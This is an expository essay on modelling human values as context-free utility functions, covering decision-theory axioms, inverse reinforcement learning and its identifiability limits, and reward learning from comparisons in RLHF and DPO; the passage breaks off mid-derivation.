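# Whether Learned Human Preferences Can Be Modelled as Context-Free Individual Utility Functions

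## What it means to model a person's values as a utility function

A utility function assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists have long used utility functions to describe and predict choice. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted them because they want machines to act on what people value, and this requires a target that a machine can compute with. Hardly anyone could write down a utility function for their own life, so these researchers have the machine estimate one, either from what people do (inverse reinforcement learning) or from which of two options people pick as better (preference learning).

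Any such estimate assumes that a person's values have the form of a utility function. Economists and philosophers debated this assumption well before anyone tried to build it into a machine.

### From preferences to numbers

Modelling a person's values as a utility function starts with a preference relation, which ranks options in pairs. A ≽ B means that she either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, she strictly prefers A; if both hold, she is indifferent. The relation does not show how much she prefers A, or why.

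Completeness is the first of the axioms that economists usually impose. It requires that, for any two options A and B, a person finds A at least as good as B (A ≽ B) or B at least as good as A (B ≽ A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the hard case of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She has no ranking of the two, which is different from being indifferent between them.

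Transitivity is the second: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The classic argument for it concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she is back where she began, 30 cents poorer. (The argument assumes that she will go on paying whatever has happened before, which a collector with a memory might not.)

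When the set of options is finite, preferences can be represented by numbers if and only if they satisfy these two axioms. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on the economic theory of choice, explains why with an example. Jill lists her options on lined paper, putting the ones she likes better on higher rows and ties on the same row. Every option gets a row because her preferences are complete, and none appears on two rows because they are transitive. Any numbers that rise with the rows are a utility function for Jill, whether 1, 2, 3 or 1, 50, 51. The numbers record only the order of the options, so utility in this sense is not pleasure or anything else that Jill could try to get more of.

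### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Numbers that record only the order of a person's preferences are not enough to rank gambles. An even chance between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is better than the 2.5 average of an even chance between options numbered 0 and 5. But relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the four options in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

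Comparing gambles requires the distances between the numbers to be meaningful. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to derive these distances from preferences alone. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds adjusted until she has no preference. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, so Amsterdam can be assigned 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well, just as temperature can be measured in either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

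The method needs two further axioms, continuity and independence. Under continuity, if C ≽ B ≽ A, there is some probability p at which a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C is as good as B. However bad A is, a small enough risk of it can be worth taking for the chance of getting C instead of B. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, but they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Under independence, if B ≽ A, mixing each with the same chance of the same third outcome doesn't change their order. Whatever two gambles have in common should not affect which one is preferred.

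Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries obey all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she ranks every lottery L by its expected utility,

EU(L) = Σ pₖ u(Oₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

It is easy to take more from this result than it contains. The theorem is conditional, and nothing in it shows that anyone's preferences do obey the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets. In the first choice a person can have $2,400 for certain, or a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, she can have 34 tickets that pay $2,400 or 33 that pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the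 certain money in the first case and the bigger prize in the second. No utility function fits both choices. The first requires

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second requires the reverse.

The theorem also has no bearing on where preferences come from or whether they are good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the fullest critique of the utility-based approach to AI, emphasises this limitation. Under the standard theory, a man who prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to one of carrots is irrational only if that preference clashes with his others, such as a preference for staying healthy. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may share the scale above even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

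The function also may not describe anything in the person's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raise this possibility about a later theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. The derived functions need not match her actual beliefs and desires, though a match may still be the best explanation of her choices. The same caution applies to von Neumann and Morgenstern's u.

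### Reading preferences off choices

If a utility function represents preferences a person already has, we need a way to find out what those preferences are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On the simplest version of this idea, called revealed preference, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. Her choices must be consistent to yield a usable ranking, and the usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. It says that if she picks X when Y is available, she never picks Y and not X from another set that contains both.

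Under the behavioural definition, completeness is almost automatic, because a person who has to choose will choose something. This matters a good deal for machine learning. If the woman with no view on pyramids and pandas has to press one of two buttons, she will press one, and the record will show a preference she didn't have. Collecting more such records would not reveal the error if they were all taken at face value.

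Most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view. A diner who prefers fish may order lamb because he doesn't know there is fish, so choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. People also have preferences between things they can't choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. We can ask people what they prefer, but it is unclear what kind of evidence their answers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an answer can be treated as another piece of behaviour or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The same ambiguity applies whenever a paid rater marks one chatbot answer as better than another.

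### Rewards over time

Much of what people value involves a series of actions, which AI researchers model using a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state when a person takes a given action in a given state. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

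Consider a commuter. Her state is where she is, what time it is and whether it is raining; her actions are to walk or to wait for the bus; the transitions include the chance that a bus turns up in the next five minutes. She loses reward for every minute in the rain and gains some for arriving on time. One whole morning is a trajectory, ξ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), and its utility is the sum of its rewards:

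U(ξ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ), for t from 1 to T.

Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t − 1). If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts as 8.1. If γ is 1, the total is the undiscounted sum of the rewards. The best policy has the highest expected total.

Writing utility as a sum of rewards at each step limits the values it can represent. Each reward depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything in the past that matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the wish to keep a promise as an example of what can be lost. Giving a friend £20 earns the same reward whether it repays a loan or is an unprompted gift, unless the designer included the loan in the state. A utility function over whole trajectories avoids this problem, but it is so flexible that almost any behaviour will fit one.

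### Allowing for mistakes

Real people don't always take the option they like best, and a model on which they never slip would break at the first slip. The usual repair is Boltzmann choice, with a name borrowed from statistical physics. The probability that a person picks option c is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c)).

When the results of a choice are uncertain, expected utility replaces U(c). Suppose someone values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and β is 1. She then picks tea with probability exp(1)/(exp(1) + exp(0)), or about 73% of the time. β measures how reliably she follows her preferences. At β = 0 she picks each drink half the time, and at β = 5 she picks tea more than 99% of the time.

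Under Boltzmann choice, the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is on offer. If we add juice to the menu, also worth 0 to her, the probability of choosing tea falls to 58% and coffee to 21%, but tea remains 2.72 times as likely as coffee. Anyone who fits this model assumes this independence before looking at the data.

The rule also assumes that people's errors are random and more frequent when little is at stake, but many human errors are systematic. For example, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and they answer the same question differently when its wording changes. A learner that uses this rule can mistake a systematic error for a preference.

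### Three separate claims

Someone who models a person's values with a single utility function, in the usual way, takes on up to three commitments.

The scalar claim is that all of a person's values fit on one scale, on which any two options can be compared. A person who fits this claim could say, "However different two jobs are, I can always say which I'd rather have, or that I like them equally." The context claim is that one ranking holds in every situation, role and set of alternatives. Such a person could say, "I like coffee better than beer at any hour and in any company." The individual claim is that one can describe a person's values without mentioning other people's attitudes, norms or shared activities. Here the person could say, "You could learn everything I care about without hearing what anyone else wants or expects."

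Almost any combination of the three claims can be true of a person. Suppose a manager has one summer job to fill and his nephew applies. As a manager he prefers the best-qualified applicant, a stranger, but as an uncle he prefers his nephew. He can always compare the two, so the scalar claim holds within each role, but the context claim fails because his ranking changes with the role. A woman who cannot compare a career abroad with living near her parents, whatever the context, fails the scalar claim but satisfies the context claim, since her ranking has the same gap everywhere. A mother may rank everything on one scale that never changes, and put first her daughter getting whatever the daughter herself wants. She satisfies the first two claims but not the third.

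The individual claim is separate from the claim that people are selfish, and either can be true of a person without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that utility functions must exclude ethical considerations, and attributes it to the selfish agents in many economic models. A vain man may care only about himself, yet he wants admiration, which is an attitude of other people. Someone who gives money so that strangers have clean water can state her aim without referring to anyone's attitudes.

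Of the three claims, only the scalar claim is built into the axioms, because completeness is an axiom. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* lists independence of context among the further assumptions that economists add, mostly without saying so, and calls it "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization". Whether a person prefers coffee or beer depends on whether it is seven in the morning or a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn, so the chapter proposes including such circumstances in the descriptions of the options. The individual claim comes in when a modeller decides what those descriptions may mention.

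### The parties

Some researchers build on utility and reward functions. They include Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose work on inverse reinforcement learning dates from 2000, and Paul Christiano and his co-authors, who used human comparisons to train deep neural networks in 2017. Companies that tune language models on human ratings rely on the same idea. Few of these people think a reward function fully describes a person. Russell, for example, lists changing preferences and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour among the open problems.

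On the other side are critics who call the approach preferentism, a word that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues borrowed from the philosophy of welfare. They break it into four theses:

1. People's behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
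3. An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

The first thesis is about what people are like, and the other three are about how agents or machines ought to behave, so someone could accept the first as a reasonable account of human psychology and still object to building a machine that maximizes anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the four as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

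Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, define the target more precisely, as a view in which each individual usually has a "complete, context-independent ordering over all possible outcomes". This phrase combines the scalar claim and the context claim. It doesn't quite amount to the individual claim, since one person's ordering can still be largely about other people. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, adopts the label and objects that preferences often focus on the individual when the system has to serve a group.

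The camps overlap. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-authored some of the main work on inferring rewards from people, is also on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' list of those who have questioned preferentism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a learned reward function for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, without much trouble. They object to using such a function outside the setting in which people made the trade-offs.

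## Learning a reward function from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the most reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would have made that behaviour sensible. This is revealed preference applied to sequences of choices. For example, a commuter who walks past a bus stop in the rain accepts discomfort now for a later benefit, and the learner has to estimate the size of both.

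### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their simplest case the learner knows how the environment works and sees the person's whole policy π, and rewards depend only on the state she is in. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward she collects from state s onwards if she keeps to her policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

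Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the action she takes must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this in a few lines. The reward for the current state drops out, because she collects it whatever she does next.

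Suppose there are only two states, A and B, and from either one Maya can choose where to be next. She always goes from A to B, and once in B she stays. From B she collects R(B) at every step, so V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ). From A she collects R(A) once and then the same stream a step later, so V(A) = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ). Her policy is optimal if V(B) ≥ V(A), and subtracting one from the other leaves

R(B) ≥ R(A).

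Every pair of rewards that meets this condition fully explains Maya's behaviour. She might get 1 in B and 0 in A, or 1,000 and 0, or −4 and −5, or 0 in both. Zero reward fits any behaviour in any environment, because every V is then zero, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, and every choice is equally good.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing a reward function that fits the observed policy and makes it outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. If we limit rewards to between −1 and 1, that rule assigns Maya a reward of 1 in B and −1 in A. But the conclusion that she dislikes A as much as she likes B comes from the rule for breaking ties, since nothing she did shows it.

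### Maximum-entropy IRL

People also make mistakes, and then there may be no reward, apart from trivial ones such as zero, that makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with mistakes and degeneracy together. They describe each trajectory ξ by a list of features f(ξ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and take its reward to be a weighted sum of them, θ · f(ξ). The learner then looks for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match those in the data. Many distributions do, so the learner takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. It has the form

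P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula is exact when each action has a certain result, and the method approximates it otherwise.) This is Boltzmann choice with whole trajectories as the options. To fit the weights, the learner computes the features that its current θ predicts, compares them with the data, raises the weight of any feature that people show more of than predicted, and repeats until the two agree.

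Zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it now predicts that all trajectories are equally likely. Mistakes also become informative. If Maya repeatedly chooses between A and B and picks B nine times in ten, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. If she always picks B, the fit keeps improving as the difference grows, so no finite difference fits best.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces and a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points. On average, the most likely predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. A rival model that applied Boltzmann choice at each junction, instead of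 to whole routes, scored 77.3%. The two models can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. If there are three such routes, and two of them begin with the same turn, the junction model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives each a third. A learner that assumes the wrong model will therefore mistake effects of the street layout for drivers' preferences.

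All three claims went into the taxi model before any data did. Time, safety, stress and fuel costs became a single cost, which the researchers could express in seconds. One set of weights covered every destination, so a run to the hospital and a run to the airport differed only in where they ended. And the researchers pooled the drivers to learn what they called a "collective utility function", with features that described roads and turns and never other people. (A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, described their aim as a context-sensitive utility function.)

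These assumptions may be harmless for predicting routes. If the drivers' reward really is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches the drivers on those features does as well as they do by their own standards, whatever their true weights are. That is enough for a satnav, but not for a machine that is supposed to find out what drivers care about.

### Cooperative IRL

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) identifies two flaws in having a machine watch people and adopt the reward it infers. First, a robot that watched someone get her morning coffee would learn to want coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

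Their alternative is a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, which depends on parameters θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates by watching her actions. Because they share the reward, both gain when the robot learns θ, which gives the human a reason to teach it.

In one of their examples, a woman wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52 and she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that began with every θ equally likely and takes her choice at face value now puts θ at 0.75 on average and makes 90 paperclips, for a total of 47.84. If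 she makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this as a sign that she is close to indifferent, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the total is more than 3 higher. A standard IRL algorithm would misread her because it assumes that people never make a worse choice for themselves in order to inform the robot.

Cooperative IRL drops the assumption that people act as if nobody were learning from them, and it allows the machine to be unsure, but it still treats preferences as context-free. The game's definition calls θ a set of "static reward parameters", fixed before the first move, so θ stays the same even when the state of the world changes. If the woman needs staples on the days she files her accounts, the designer has to include those days in the state, or the robot will treat her choices on them as evidence about the same θ.

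### Carrying a reward to a new environment

A learner could avoid most of these difficulties by copying behaviour directly. Researchers infer rewards instead largely because they expect a reward to remain useful in new environments. A commuter's route is useless in another city, but her dislike of walking in the rain should still apply there. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) traces this motivation to Ng and co-authors in 2000.

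Transfer works only if her reward is the same in the new city, which is the context claim. The manager prefers the best-qualified applicant at work and his nephew at home. A machine that learned his reward from his hiring decisions, and then advised him on whom to lend money to, would pass over the nephew for a stranger with a better credit record. The hiring data contain no sign of this problem. Most technical work on transfer assumes the reward is stable and studies a different problem, which is that the learner may have picked the wrong one of the rewards that fit the behaviour.

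Reward shaping shows how wrong that choice can be. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can alter.

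Suppose that Maya gets 1 for every step that ends in B and nothing for the others, and that γ is 0.9. With Φ(B) = 20 and Φ(A) = 0, the formula gives a different reward function, which we can assign to a second person, Nora. Nora gets 19 for arriving in B, loses 1 for every further step she stays there, loses 20 if she goes back to A, and gets nothing for staying in A. Unlike Maya, Nora likes getting to B but not being there. Yet both go to B and stay. In each state, the better action is worth exactly 1 more than the worse one for both of them, so under Boltzmann choice they also choose the worse action equally often.

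Suppose a machine attributes Nora's reward to Maya and plans more patiently than she does, with γ at 0.99. Going to B and staying there scores 19 − 99 = −80, while staying in A scores 0, so the machine would keep Maya out of B permanently.

A second ambiguity arises when rewards depend on the outcome of an action. If a drinks machine gives tea half the time and coffee half the time, someone who values tea at 10 and coffee at 0 will use it exactly as often as someone who values them the other way round. If the machine starts giving only tea, the person who values coffee should stop using it.

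Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalised such cases into theorems covering people who act optimally, follow Boltzmann choice, or follow a version of maximum entropy. The learner has no guarantee that a reward will lead to the right behaviour if it uses that reward under transition probabilities that differ at all from those under which it observed the person, or, in all but trivial environments, under a different discount factor. Even when the change is tiny, some reward that fits the original data perfectly is as far from the true reward in the new setting as their measure of distance allows. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee of transfer but don't establish how often transfer fails in practice.

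### Watching the same person in several environments

One remedy is to observe people in more varied environments. Their choices at a second drinks machine that gives tea 80% of the time would soon distinguish the tea drinker from the coffee drinker. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this. If people's behaviour is random in the way maximum-entropy models assume, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on states and actions, which rules out the tea-and-coffee ambiguity from the start. It also assumes that the learner knows the person's policy exactly.

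Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that such conditions do not guarantee transfer when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations. They replaced the yes-or-no test of whether two environments differ enough with a measure of how much they differ. If two experts share a reward and act in environments that differ sufficiently by this measure, the reward learned from them transfers to any environment. Under some conditions, a reward learned from a single expert still transfers when the environment changes slightly.

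In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that, after each demonstration, picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a set of 100 random mazes, a version that did this from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes where no goal could be reached. A simulated expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the non-goal squares.

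They also trained learners on small artificial environments, with 100 demonstrations each, and tested them on 1,000 environments they had not seen. Each learner's score is its loss in the worst of these, measured by the expert's own reward, so lower is better. In the harder of two conditions, choosing environments actively gave 12.6, cycling through them 19.6, and IRL in one fixed environment 24.4. Copying the expert's behaviour from one environment gave 20.0. Copying also beat single-environment IRL in the easier condition, by 15.1 to 18.2. So inferring a reward was not enough to generalise better than imitation. The advantage came from using varied environments, but this has a limit. Villin and colleagues state as a theorem that if none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, no number of demonstrations in them will correct the error.

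The simulated expert in these experiments has the same reward function in every environment, and the learner is given her error rate. If a real person's reward function changed between environments, the same algorithm would attribute the changes in her behaviour to the environments and fit a single compromise reward function, which might not describe her in any of them.

### Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

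Adding more environments does not help with a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and lapses. The learner must infer R from the resulting behaviour, p(R), alone.

Maya may be rational and like B, or she may dislike B and be anti-rational, always taking the action that serves her worst. If a planner p and a reward R explain her behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment, so watching her elsewhere can't show which is right. If her behaviour includes what she says, asking her won't help either, since an anti-rational Maya who dislikes B would say that she likes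 it. In fact, any reward fits her behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it. A machine that tries to play safe against all these possibilities can't do well, because whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the greatest possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains Maya can generate her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But given her policy, a few more lines of code produce an absurd pair in which she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the largest immediate reward. This pair implies that she never makes a mistake, yet it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The anti-rational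 pair is also nearly as simple as the rational one, since it adds only two minus signs.

They argue that a sensible account of a real person has to be longer because it contains facts about her biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. This last step is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct answer is a single symbol. The problem of the anti-rational pair is harder to avoid, because it requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little length.

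The result is a problem for other accounts of motivation as well as for utility functions. Someone who thinks that people act on norms or virtues, and sometimes fall short of them, also has to separate the standard from the lapse, and the theorem rules out doing so from behaviour and simplicity alone. Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough.

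One candidate prior is resource rationality, the view that people make good use of limited time and attention, and that much of their apparent error comes from saving both. A shopper who buys the first acceptable jam may have judged, correctly, that comparing twenty jars wasn't worth ten minutes. This prior excludes the anti-rational planner, because working out the worst option and choosing it saves no thought. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the prior will be enough. Many biases look efficient only in the environment humans evolved in, so the approach assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution optimised for, an assumption they consider certainly false. They also expect the approach to be extremely difficult to carry out.

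### When the model of behaviour is wrong

In practice researchers assume a planner, usually an optimal or a Boltzmann one, and hope that it is close enough to how the person plans. Suppose a woman means to go to bed early but stays up every night because she gives the next half hour more weight than the next morning. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann planner will infer that she likes being tired. Owain Evans and co-authors built learners that infer this kind of inconsistency over time together with the person's preferences, an approach that works for biases the designer has thought of.

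Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice will still find the best policy for the environment where it observed the person, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state. It will rank all policies correctly only if the person's choices are Boltzmann, though its value of β can be wrong. No standard model tolerates even a slightly wrong discount factor, which designers often choose more or less arbitrarily.

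Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce a very large error in the reward. They add that the proof relies on people who care very little about anything, for whom a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference, and that such people may be rare. They cite experiments by Chan and co-authors (2021), which confirmed that a wrong behaviour model can cause large errors in the reward but found that the errors shrink as the model improves.

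Recent work has tried to relax the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning how. If the reward learner assumes only that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero, it can infer her favourite action in each state but in general nothing else about her preferences. Assuming Boltzmann choice bounds the error in the whole reward function, with bounds that depend on how often she visits each state. The information about how much she prefers one thing to another therefore comes from the assumed pattern of her mistakes. The paper also points out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action, which makes Boltzmann choice an odd model of limited rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive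 Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps Boltzmann choice but lets β vary, mainly for learning from comparisons, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples. Researchers collect behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward, train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour, and apply it to tasks where they don't know the reward. An earlier study that the paper cites estimated people's skill at a driving task from the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad. The approach avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by using information from outside the behaviour, in this case the researchers' knowledge that drivers want to miss the obstacles. But it also requires people to make similar mistakes on both sets of tasks, and how well someone steers around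 obstacles may reveal little about the mistakes she makes when choosing a pension.

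## Learning a reward function from comparisons

In preference learning, people answer a narrow question instead of being observed as they go about their lives. A rater sees a prompt and two possible chatbot replies, and she marks the one she thinks is better. There is no need to infer what she was trying to do, as there would be with data on her commute, but learning a reward function from her marks still requires a model of how they depend on the reward.

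### From marks to a trained chatbot

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

This is Boltzmann choice between two options, with β = 1. For example, a reply whose reward is 3 higher than the other's is chosen 95% of the time. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change them.

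Researchers typically build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. They then train it to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. Each comparison adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to the loss, which is 0.05 if the winner's reward is 3 higher than the loser's and 3.05 if it is 3 lower. The trained model can score replies that no rater has seen.

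In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage trains the chatbot on those scores. The chatbot's policy π gives a probability to every possible reply y, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the chatbot's policy before this stage, the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

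Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and co-authors proposed in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above has a known form, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. We can therefore put the chatbot's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the chatbot has an implied reward difference of λ ln 4. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that DPO still assumes people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

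Both methods assume the scalar claim, since they give each reply to a prompt a single number. They allow for some context, because the reward can vary with the prompt. But the model leaves out anything else that affects a rater's judgment.

### One function for many raters

The largest omission from the reward function is usually the rater's identity. RLHF was meant for one person's feedback, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that developers almost always train on labels pooled from many people.

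Suppose 60% of raters value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Each rater always picks the reply she values more, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. The best fit solves σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

That number doesn't match the difference in utility for any rater, which is 1 in the first group and −10 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split means that a single person is wavering between two replies of almost equal value, but each of these raters consistently prefers one reply. The chatbot will learn to give A, even though the mean utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. The comparison data would be the same if the second group valued B at 1,000 or at 0.01.

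Whether A is the wrong reply depends on how we compare people's utilities. The utilities in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem have no common unit, so averaging them needs a further justification, usually a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If every person and the machine obey the axioms, everyone has the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, which make B the better reply. A would be better only if a rater in the second group counted for less than 15% as much as one in the first. Someone who thinks such weights are meaningless has no grounds to object that the chatbot gives the reply with the lower mean, but the fitted function is still not any person's utility function.

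*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats pooling as one case of a wider problem called hidden context, meaning anything that affects the preference labels but isn't given to the reward model. Its main example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the customers are well off and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to stop mentioning the grant, which makes replies slightly shorter for most users but withholds information that poorer students need to pay for college.

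Hidden context can also affect a single rater. Her preferences may depend on the day of the week, or she may judge some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. If nobody records the day or the criterion, the learner fits one function to several rankings.

### Why the result is a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted function ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks her above a rival. This is equivalent to scoring each option by its average probability of beating another option picked at random.

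The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change in any reward can improve matters, and calculus turns this into one condition for each option a:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

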